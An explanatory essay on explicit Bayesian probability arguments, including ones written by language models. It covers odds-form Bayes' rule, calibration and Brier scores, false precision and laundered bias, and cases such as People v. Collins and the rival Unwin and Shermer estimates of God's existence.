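# False precision and hidden bias in explicit probability arguments by AI

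## What an explicit probability argument is and what is disputed about it

An explicit probability argument states its reasoning in numbers. The person making it says how probable a claim was before the evidence, gives each piece of evidence a numerical weight, and combines these numbers into a final probability using a rule of probability theory. Statisticians have long worked this way with data. Some people also argue this way about history, medicine and politics, where most of the numbers are personal judgements. Language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) will write such an argument on almost any question when asked.

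Suppose a user asks a model whether social media is a main cause of the rise in depression among teenagers, and gets this answer:

> Before looking at the evidence, I put the claim at 40%. Depression rose as smartphones spread, which is 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Surveys find more depression among heavy users, and in some experiments, people who gave up social media felt better. Each of these two findings is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by all three ratios makes the claim 87% likely.

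The answer is invented, but its arithmetic is correct, and a reader can check it in a minute. The reliability of the 87% depends on the starting 40% and the weights of 2.5, 2 and 2, which can't be looked up in any table. A model that started from 20% and gave the same three findings weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 would get 33%, also with correct arithmetic.

Researchers already build systems along these lines. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one method in which a language model estimates the weight of each new observation and a fixed formula combines the weights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports on training models to imitate an ideal reasoner of this kind.

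### Bayes' rule in odds form

The formula is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:4 mean one case in which the claim is true for every four in which it is false, which is a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the claim before one considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim after one considers the evidence. With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn.

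*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) teaches the rule with a medical test. A patient comes from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of being sick are 1:4. The test is positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, a likelihood ratio of 3, so a positive result moves the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A second test is positive for 80% of sick people and 40% of healthy people, a likelihood ratio of 2. If that test is positive too, the odds become 6:4, a probability of 60%.

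Counting patients gives the same result. Of 500 such patients, 100 are sick and 400 are healthy. The first test is positive for 90 of the sick and 120 of the healthy. The second is positive for 72 of those 90 and 48 of those 120, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. Of the 120 patients with two positive results, 72, or 60%, are sick.

The weight of evidence has to be a ratio because evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it. If a test came back positive for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, the ratio would be 1, and the result wouldn't change the probability that someone was sick. "Likelihood" refers to the probability of the evidence given the claim, which is easy to confuse with the probability of the claim given the evidence. The encyclopedia's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the terminology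 unfortunate but by now unavoidable. In that entry's example, 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens, which doesn't mean that a senior citizen had a 57% chance of dying that year.

Patients are easy to count, but policy questions often have no obvious equivalent. Jonas Vollmer's proposal *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* uses admittedly made-up numbers to estimate whether minimum wages are good for low-skilled workers. It starts from even odds. Theoretical arguments that minimum wages raise unemployment get a ratio of 1:3, a favourable empirical paper gets 1.2, and a survey of economists gets 5. The product is 2, so the posterior odds are 2:1, or 67%. Changing the survey's ratio to 10 raises the answer to 80%, and changing it to 20 raises it to 89%. Finding the right ratio by counting would require many cases in which minimum wages were harmful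 and economists endorsed them anyway. Nobody has those cases, so the 5 rests on someone's sense of how often such surveys mislead.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance may have been right to do so even if the day stays dry, so a single forecast proves little. A long run of forecasts is more informative because one can check its calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated run, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* presents weather forecasters as the model of good calibration. They get a great deal of feedback, and when they give rain a 30% chance, it rains about 30% of the time.

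Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That 30% is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Base rates often serve as priors. *Superforecasting* (Brand, 2015), a summary of a talk by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gives the example of Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria: most dictators stay in office for a very long time, so a forecaster should start from that fact and use it to interpret the week's news from Syria.

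But choosing the "same kind" of event is itself a judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had ever done so, but one could class the event with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. There is no reason to expect the three base rates to match.

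The Brier score combines calibration and usefulness in one number. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 60% to one that doesn't, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.6, their squares are 0.04 and 0.36, and the score is 0.20. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so this forecaster did slightly better than someone who knows nothing. A bolder forecaster who gave the same two events 95% and 90% would score 0.41.

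Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is strictly proper. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 90%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. If the rule used the gap without squaring it, the same person would expect 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

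Even a proper scoring rule requires a single number, but as Narayanan and Kapoor note, a forecaster's belief about something very uncertain is usually a wide range. Reporting the mean of that range then gives the best expected score. For someone who finds 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally plausible, the mean is about 7%, though the middle value is 1%.

### False precision and laundered bias

False precision is stating a number more exactly than the knowledge behind it warrants, with too many digits or too narrow a range. The invented answer about social media is an example, because it calculated 87% from round guesses. If the prior could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the combined likelihood ratio of the three pieces of evidence could be anywhere from 5 to 20, the posterior could be anywhere from 68% to 95%.

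Readers are likely to take the 87 as a sign of care. Speakers use round numbers, including multiples of 5, to signal an approximation, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how people and machines express doubt. People usually accept "50" for 52, but "52" can seem misleading when the value is 50. A person who says 87% has usually done some work to rule out 85% and 90%. A language model that multiplies four guesses gets an unround number automatically, and the review warns that numbers from machines in particular can imply precision that isn't there.

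Laundered bias is a different fault, in which a writer's prior leaning affects the choice of inputs and then looks like the result of a calculation. The metaphor is at least a decade old. Ceglowski (2016) applied it to computer systems in *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, and Narayanan and Kapoor subtitle their essay "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". The writer need not be dishonest. Someone who already thinks social media is harmful may choose 2.5 for the first piece of evidence where a sceptic would choose 1.5, and both may be sincere.

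False precision and hidden bias can occur separately. An even-handed analyst who reports a hunch as "52.3%" is being falsely precise but not biased. A partisan who skews every input in the same direction and then reports "somewhere between 70% and 95%" is hiding a bias, and the wide range may even make the result look modest. Rounding and wider ranges reduce false precision but don't correct the bias.

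*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes a separate precaution against each. Its method can reduce the weight of every piece of evidence by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which guards against overconfident totals. With a power of one half, the combined weight of 10 in the social media example would fall to about 3.2, and the 87% to 68%. The method also removes the current probability from the summary the model uses to weigh the next observation, so that this probability doesn't influence how the model interprets new evidence. This seems sensible, but it can't remove a bias the model acquired in training, since that would affect the weights it gives to evidence even with the current probability hidden.

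### Questions that resolve and questions that stay in dispute

A resolvable question is one whose answer will become known, so that someone can later score a probability given now. Between 2011 and 2015, according to Brand, the US intelligence research agency IARPA put about 500 of these questions to thousands of amateur forecasters, including whether Assad would still be in power at the end of the next year. A disputed question, such as whether social media is a main cause of teenage depression, is one on which informed people disagree and for which no agreed answer is expected soon. The distinction even affects how bets are settled. Rootclaim, a project that stakes $100,000 on its own Bayesian analyses, will wait for the answer if one is coming and otherwise has a panel of judges decide, as Scott Alexander explains in *Practically-A-Book Review*.

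On resolvable questions, slanted inputs and unearned confidence both eventually lead to bad scores. Nobody can calculate the calibration or Brier score of answers to disputed questions while the truth remains unknown, so any evidence that a person or a model is good at such questions has to come from somewhere else, usually from their record on resolvable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that records transfer this way. They would not change their beliefs at all if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because the two tasks are too different.

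Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scores can miss large errors about rare events even when the questions do resolve. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, that forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet they calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster was better. That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still about two hundred times the size of the IARPA tournament.

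One way round the problem is to replace a disputed question with ones that can be resolved, which Holden Karnofsky recommends as a habit in *Bayesian Mindset*. "This bill is bad for America" might become "this bill means a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years", and people can bet on that. But the new question may no longer capture the old one. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but didn't think it meant much, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

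### Three views of what the numbers do

Karnofsky thinks stating numbers opens assumptions to criticism. He describes a debate in the US House of Representatives over a spending bill, in which one side spoke of suffering families and the other of the wages of future generations. He can't tell whether they disagreed about what the bill would do or about how much to care about the people it would affect. If each side had given probabilities for the bill's effects and said how it valued them, the difference would have been plain, and people could later have checked whose predictions were closer. Karnofsky doesn't think this requires data. To estimate an event's probability, he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and asks the most he would pay for the ticket and the least he would sell it for. For fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, he would neither pay $80 nor sell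 for $20, so his probability is between 20% and 80%, and research can narrow that range.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less and gives critics less to disagree with. He also notes that the format can bias the result. His argument multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises, and people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the final probability. Three premises at 80% each give 51%, and six give 26%. Critics can raise this objection only because the premises and their probabilities are stated explicitly, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's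 view.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers hide assumptions behind arithmetic. Most probabilities people encounter come from a grounded method, such as an insurer's accident records or a physical model of asteroid impacts, so people tend to trust a quantified risk more than a verbal one. There are no comparable past events or reliable theory for estimating the risk of extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that experts turn vague fears into exact figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%.

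They object only to the use of such forecasts in public policy, and they ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind each figure. An explicit probability argument only partly meets this request, because it mostly moves the unexplained judgement from the conclusion to the inputs. Instead of one unexplained 87%, the reader gets an unexplained 40%, a 2.5 and two 2s. This is an improvement if the reader has independent grounds for judging the inputs, but otherwise it may only look like one. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are useful to policymakers alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions, partly because they let people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress.

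That reply depends on keeping score, which is central to *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011). Politicians blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm, and each party suspects that the estimates favor the other. The paper proposes a measure of accuracy that both sides accept in advance. Brand summarizes Tetlock's advice as "KEEP SCORE". On this view, numbers help when someone scores them, because scoring provides feedback.

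Karnofsky would agree that track records are valuable, and so, within limits, would Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of AI milestones because skill at those can be measured. They disagree about disputed questions, where feedback can't support the case for writing the numbers down. That case depends instead on critics actually challenging the 2.5. If most readers skip to the 87%, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, even if all the working is shown.

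## What Bayes' rule guarantees and where judgement enters

Bayes' rule guarantees that a conclusion is consistent with the inputs. Anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood ratios in an explicit probability argument must also accept the posterior, or hold conflicting beliefs. Philosophers call this consistency coherence and often use bets to explain why it matters. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) gives the example of a fight in which either A hit B or B hit A. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 50% should be willing to pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if A hit B, and $5 for one that pays $10 if B hit A. The tickets cost $11 together and only one pays out, so the buyer loses $1 either way.

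Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that NASA faked the moon landings can coherently stay that sure after seeing every photograph, if they give each one a likelihood ratio of 1 because a forger would have produced the same pictures. Analysts of the origin of COVID-19 have used Bayes' rule to reach opposite conclusions. Coherence restricts how beliefs change much more than it restricts where they start. A coherent reasoner can't expect new evidence to move them, on average, in a particular direction (the martingale property).

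With enough data, the starting probability stops mattering. Ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by 1,024, which takes a sceptic from 10% to 99.1% and a believer from 90% to 99.99%. Only people who started at exactly 0% or 100% would not move. Hahn and Oaksford count this convergence among the attractions of the approach, though they accept that most everyday arguments lack that much evidence. The example also assumes that the sceptic and the believer agree that each ratio is 2. If the sceptic thought each ratio was 1, the same findings would leave the sceptic at 10%.

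### A theory of argument strength

Hahn and Oaksford make the best case for the format. They argue that probability theory can explain why one argument is strong and another with the same structure is weak. Logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, as when someone concludes that a drug is safe because nobody has observed toxic effects. Suppose a test detects 80% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the drug is toxic as if it is safe. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely if the drug is safe (95% against 20%). So the argument from ignorance is weaker than the positive one, as most people feel, but it still gives some support. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a much worse argument, which Hahn and Oaksford attribute to the lack of any good test for ghosts and the low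 prior most people give them.

The theory also distinguishes two meanings of "a strong argument": how convinced the audience is after hearing it, which is the posterior, and how much it changed their belief, which the likelihood ratio measures. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, and a believer will remain convinced after hearing it, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it doesn't change their degree of belief.

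This separation helps people find where they disagree. Two readers with priors of 20% and 60% who both accept a likelihood ratio of 4 will end at 50% and 86%, and they will know that the remaining difference comes from their priors. If they disagree about the strength of the evidence, they must differ over some likelihood ratio, and they can look for it. Hahn and Oaksford develop the theory at greater length, with experiments, in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007).

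### Where judgement enters

People can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong an argument is once they have the probabilities. Someone still has to decide which probabilities the argument needs and supply their values.

A likelihood ratio compares a claim with its alternatives, so it depends heavily on which alternatives the arguer has thought of. In *Trial by Mathematics*, the legal scholar Tribe (1971) discusses an example from Finkelstein and Fairley, who supported using Bayesian methods in court. Police find a palm print like the defendant's on the knife that killed his girlfriend, and one person in a thousand has such a print. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly have left the print, and that an innocent man's would match only by coincidence. The ratio is then 1,000, which raises a prior of 25% to 99.7%. But the murderer might have used the defendant's own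 knife to frame him, and a guilty man might have worn gloves. Tribe gives each of these possibilities a 10% chance, which lowers the ratio to about 9 and the posterior to 75%. Even if nobody else on earth shared the print, the chance of a frame-up would keep the ratio at 9.

The arguer also chooses which evidence to include. At the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer accused of passing secrets to Germany, a prosecution witness pointed to four coincidences among 26 letters in a document. He put the chance of each at 0.2 and multiplied to get 0.0016. Tribe explains that this is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts, and that in 26 attempts, four or more are more likely than not. Searching a large literature for findings that favour a claim creates the same problem. Even if each finding is genuine and fairly weighted, ten favourable studies prove little, because a determined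 advocate would have found ten whether or not the claim was true.

Priors are hard to set even for someone who claims no opinion. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, says that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Hahn and Oaksford describe an urn that holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, with half the coloured balls red and half blue. If we count two possibilities, white and coloured, the neutral probability that the first ball is white is 1/2. If we count three, white, red and blue, it is 1/3. They reply that nobody is ever totally ignorant, and that drawing balls will soon correct either starting point. Alexander would probably accept this, but on a disputed question there may be no comparable evidence to correct the prior.

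The prior may also contain evidence that the arguer is about to count again. Tribe notes that police who have found a palm print are unlikely to charge someone whose palm doesn't match, so a juror who begins with some suspicion of the accused has partly counted the print already. Like the juror, a language model trained on text about a controversy would have difficulty giving a prior that excludes the evidence in that text.

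The likelihood ratios leave the most room for hidden bias, because there are many of them and each can look modest. Suppose ten pieces of evidence are neutral, with a true ratio of 1, but an arguer who leans towards the claim inflates each ratio to 1.5, perhaps by calling a finding 60% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false, when 50% would be right for both. Together, the ten ratios turn even odds into about 58:1, or a probability of 98%. If each ratio is only 1.2 (60% against 50%), the result is still 86%. A critic would struggle to show that any one of these judgements was unreasonable.

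Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel. If each of the ten ratios were off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6, enough to move 50% to 22% or 78%. Raising the combined weight to a power below 1, the precaution from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, helps only a little when the errors all favour the same side. With a power of one half, the 98% becomes 88%, which is still a very confident estimate for ten findings that support neither side.

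Multiplying the ratios also requires each one to take account of the evidence already counted. Suppose the prior odds are 1:10, and two newspapers each carry a report that is ten times as likely if the claim is true. If their reporters worked independently, the odds become 100:10, or 91%. If the second paper repeated the first, its report adds no evidence, and the probability is 50%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the second paper would copy any report in the first, and that each paper, working alone, would run the report 50% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. Once the first report is out, the second is 75% likely if the claim is true and 52.5% likely if it is false. The ratio for the second report is then only about 1.4, and the probability of the claim is 59%.

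A California prosecutor made this mistake in *People v. Collins* in the 1960s. Witnesses to a robbery described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assigned probabilities to six characteristics, without evidence for any of the figures, and multiplied them to get one chance in 12 million that a random couple would match. He treated the beard and the moustache as independent, though many men with beards also have moustaches, and he included "interracial couple in car" as another separate factor, at one in a thousand. The jury convicted, but the state supreme court reversed the verdict.

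Related pieces of evidence can each point one way and together point the other. In another of Tribe's examples, a robbery that took fifteen minutes happened between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. A sighting of the suspect half a mile away at 3:10 counts against him, and so does one in the same place at 3:20. Together they clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery.

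Finally, the whole model may be wrong, through a mistake in the reasoning or a misunderstanding of the question. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has published on adjusting estimates for this possibility, raised it in the comments on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose an argument puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If the accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance when the argument is flawed, its overall chance is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

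### Three objections

Tribe's deeper worry was that people who use numbers neglect whatever they can't easily quantify. Finkelstein, a legal scholar, and Fairley, who taught statistics, both overlooked the obvious possibility that someone had framed the defendant. Tribe thinks they missed it because it was hard to fit into the formula. A juror who hears "99.7%" and is then told to remember that the defendant might have been framed has no clear way to combine the two. Tribe concludes that quantifying only some of the important variables may lead to more mistakes than quantifying none.

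He offers no experiments to support this, and he limits the objection to the formal use of mathematics at trial. In a footnote he also accepts the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's point that mathematics is very useful for showing the source and size of such distortions. This is a large concession, because a prosecutor who argued in words could also have forgotten the frame-up, and nobody could then have calculated that leaving it out made a difference of 25 percentage points.

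In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, objects to estimating the good a charity does per dollar by multiplying several rough guesses and then acting on the result without adjusting it. He argues that even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high, the result is only one piece of evidence and should be weighed against a prior according to its reliability. His example is the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, which gave each beer the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars, before counting the real ones. Three five-star reviews therefore produced a rating of about 4.0, and a hundred produced about 4.9.

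Karnofsky's charity example uses a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. The adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, larger estimates produce smaller adjusted values, so an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 adjusts to about 0.01. The same logic applies to a probability of 98% calculated from ten rough ratios, since an extreme result from an unreliable calculation is often a large error.

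The size of the adjustment depends on a prior that nobody can look up. David Barry, commenting on the post, took an estimate of $100 per life saved, assumed it described a charity at the 95th percentile, and worked out the cost per life saved at a typical charity. The answer was $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed by a factor of ten thousand, and $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Ord agreed that rough estimates need adjusting but thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for some of Karnofsky's cases.

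Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make the adjustment explicitly. He thought that formulas that are too rough lose more in accuracy than they gain in transparency, and he preferred to state an intuition openly as an intuition. He admitted that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants. His position is more compatible with his *Bayesian Mindset* than it may seem. There he recommends putting a betting price on a conclusion, which can be an intuition in numerical form, whereas here he objects to conclusions calculated from rough parts.

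In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to arguments that multiply probabilities across a chain of stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. The same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets had him at about 75%. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges. The mistake was probably in the estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four hard tests is probably stronger than he seemed, and his chance of passing the fifth should be well above 50%. People find it hard to revise their views that far when they are only imagining that he passed the earlier stages.

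Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, which lowers the overall probability for the reason Carlsmith gave. He recommends never arguing this way. He criticised Jeff Kaufman, among others, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that businesses predict sales quite well by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step. He granted that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully believe in them.

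Kaufman seems right that the arithmetic is sound, though he couldn't measure his steps as a business can. An alarmist can also raise the estimate by listing more routes to a disaster, just as a sceptic can lower it by listing more stages. Ten independent routes, each with a 10% probability, give a 65% chance that at least one leads to the disaster.

### The defence of made-up numbers

Alexander's earlier defence of rough numbers, Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), compares them with the intuition people would otherwise use. His main example is a problem about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false positive. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. If a doctor can't remember how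 common the disease is and makes up 3%, Bayes' rule gives 20%, which is wrong but much closer than 80%. Alexander's test is whether making up numbers leads to smaller errors than reasoning without them.

The example favours his case because two of the three inputs are measured and the doctor guesses only one. In the argument about social media and depression, all four inputs were guesses. The correct answer is also unknown, so we can't show that intuition would have done worse.

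His argument about bias applies more widely. He says people approve of a war under one president and condemn the same war under the next, and that they would find this harder if they had to put a number on the suffering war causes before they knew the question. Verbal arguments have every weakness described above. A columnist who uses no numbers still decides which explanations to consider and which findings to mention, and may treat two reports from one source as confirming each other. Ten findings that the columnist calls "suggestive" may persuade readers as much as ten ratios of 1.5, but critics cannot check the argument by recalculating it.

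But in Alexander's war example, the protection comes from choosing the number before knowing how it will be used. Someone who picks a prior and ten ratios in one sitting, with the conclusion already in mind, doesn't have that protection, and neither does a language model that writes the whole argument in a single answer.

When a commenter on the post raised the problem of false precision, Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up, and that the numbers aren't always worth the risk.

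### Sensitivity analysis

Several commenters also wanted anyone who makes up numbers to run a sensitivity analysis, recalculating with different inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Hahn and Oaksford give a similar answer to critics who say that probabilities demand an exactness nobody has. For most purposes it doesn't matter whether a length is 5.687 or 5.689 cm. Similarly, someone making an argument can use only five probabilities, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and check whether finer ones would make a difference.

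One can also work backwards to find which inputs would reverse the conclusion. The three ratios in the social media argument multiply to 10, so the claim is more likely than not for any prior above about 9%. If the prior is 40%, the ratios only need to multiply to more than 1.5. These thresholds are more useful to a critic than the 87%, because they show how wrong the inputs would have to be to change the conclusion.

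Finkelstein and Fairley proposed giving jurors a table of this kind. The first three rows below follow the part Tribe reproduces. The last row adds his figures of a 10% chance of a frame-up and a 10% chance that a guilty man left no matching print.

| How common the print is | Prior 1% | Prior 25% | Prior 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
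| 1 in 1,000, with Tribe's two additions | 8% | 75% | 96% |

Jurors who saw only the first three rows would learn how much the prior matters, but not that there could have been a frame-up. Varying the inputs in a model doesn't reveal a missing one. It can also miss shading if the analyst changes one input at a time. In the example with ten neutral findings, correcting any one ratio from 1.5 to 1 only lowers the answer from 98% to 97%. The analyst has to change all ten together, and will do so only after suspecting that they are biased in the same direction.

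### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The committee's lowest and highest probabilities give the range. When evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately. If their priors run from 10% to 60% and they all accept a likelihood ratio of 4, their posteriors run from 31% to 86%. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that a person who saw thin evidence perfectly clearly could still judge an exact number "unwarranted and arbitrary".

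One objection is that a wide enough range never narrows. Suppose the committee includes every prior strictly between 0% and 100%, as total ignorance might seem to require. However strong the evidence, some members started out so sceptical that they remain near 0%, and the range still runs from 0% to 100%. Vallinder examines this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* for the view that the set should include every opinion compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. For example, a committee with priors from 1% to 99% would move to between 91% and nearly 100% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But someone has to justify stopping at 1%, which is another judgement about priors.

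New information can also make a range wider, an effect called dilation. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the probability of heads is exactly 50%, while an unrelated claim has a range of 10% to 90%. A truthful witness then reveals only that the two match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Heads is now as probable as the claim, so its range is also 10% to 90%. The range would be the same if the witness had said that they didn't match. It seems odd that an honest witness is certain to make one's opinion about the coin vaguer. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether a different updating rule, or limits on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, could prevent this.

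Alexander doesn't think a probability needs to convey how much its author knows. He would give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and also on a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask. But the two coins call for different reactions to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, a coin known to be fair still has a 50% chance of landing heads, while someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now say 92%. A single precise prior over the possible biases can represent that difference, but the 50% alone leaves it out. A range also has a practical drawback, because someone whose range is 31% to 86% still doesn't know whether to accept a bet at even odds.

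### Matching remedies to faults

The other faults each need their own remedy. Reserving some probability for unlisted explanations allows for the frame-up, though the amount reserved will be a guess. Giving a group of related findings one joint likelihood ratio avoids double counting. Writing down the ratios before calculating the result makes it harder to adjust them towards a preferred answer, but doesn't remove any bias the arguer already had.

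Giving a range instead of a single number can address false precision, but not bias in which evidence is included. Suppose there are twenty relevant findings, ten with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a claim and ten equally strong against it, so even odds should stay even. An advocate lists only the favourable ten and cautiously gives each a ratio of anywhere from 1.2 to 1.5. The resulting probability is between 86% and 98%, although the correct answer is 50%. The bias can be corrected only if somebody finds the other ten. In a trial that job falls to the opposing lawyer, but Tribe doubted that even this would be enough, since two experts had already missed the frame-up.

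## Cases where rival Bayesian analyses reached opposite conclusions

In 2003 Stephen Unwin, a risk consultant and former physicist, published a book that used Bayes' rule to calculate a 67% probability that God exists. The sceptical writer Michael Shermer put his own numbers into the same formula, which needs only a few inputs, and got 2%.

Both men started from 50%, which for Unwin represented "maximum ignorance". Each then assigned six kinds of evidence a likelihood ratio of 10, 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.1. *God's Number Is Up* (Shermer, 2004) printed both sets of ratios.

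| Evidence | Unwin | Shermer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise goodness | 10 | 0.5 | 20 times |
| Moral evil exists | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Natural evil exists | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Answered prayers | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| Miracles such as resurrection | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Religious experiences | 2 | 0.1 | 20 times |
| All six multiplied | 2 | 0.00025 | 8,000 times |

Unwin's ratios give odds of 2:1, or 67%, the figure he published. Shermer's ratios give odds of 1:4,000, or 0.025%. Shermer published 2%, which is eighty times too high, perhaps because he misread 0.02% as the proportion 0.02. Readers can find the error only because he printed his inputs.

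The prior had nothing to do with the disagreement between Unwin and Shermer, and even a large change in it would have mattered less than the ratios they assigned to the evidence. Thomas, in *Book Review*, reports that Unwin's evidence raises a prior of 10% to 18%, and a prior of 75% to 86%. Those two priors differ by a factor of 27 in odds, while the two men's combined ratios differ by a factor of 8,000. Goodness and religious experience together account for a factor of 400 of that difference. If Shermer had accepted Unwin's figures for just those two, his answer would have been 9%.

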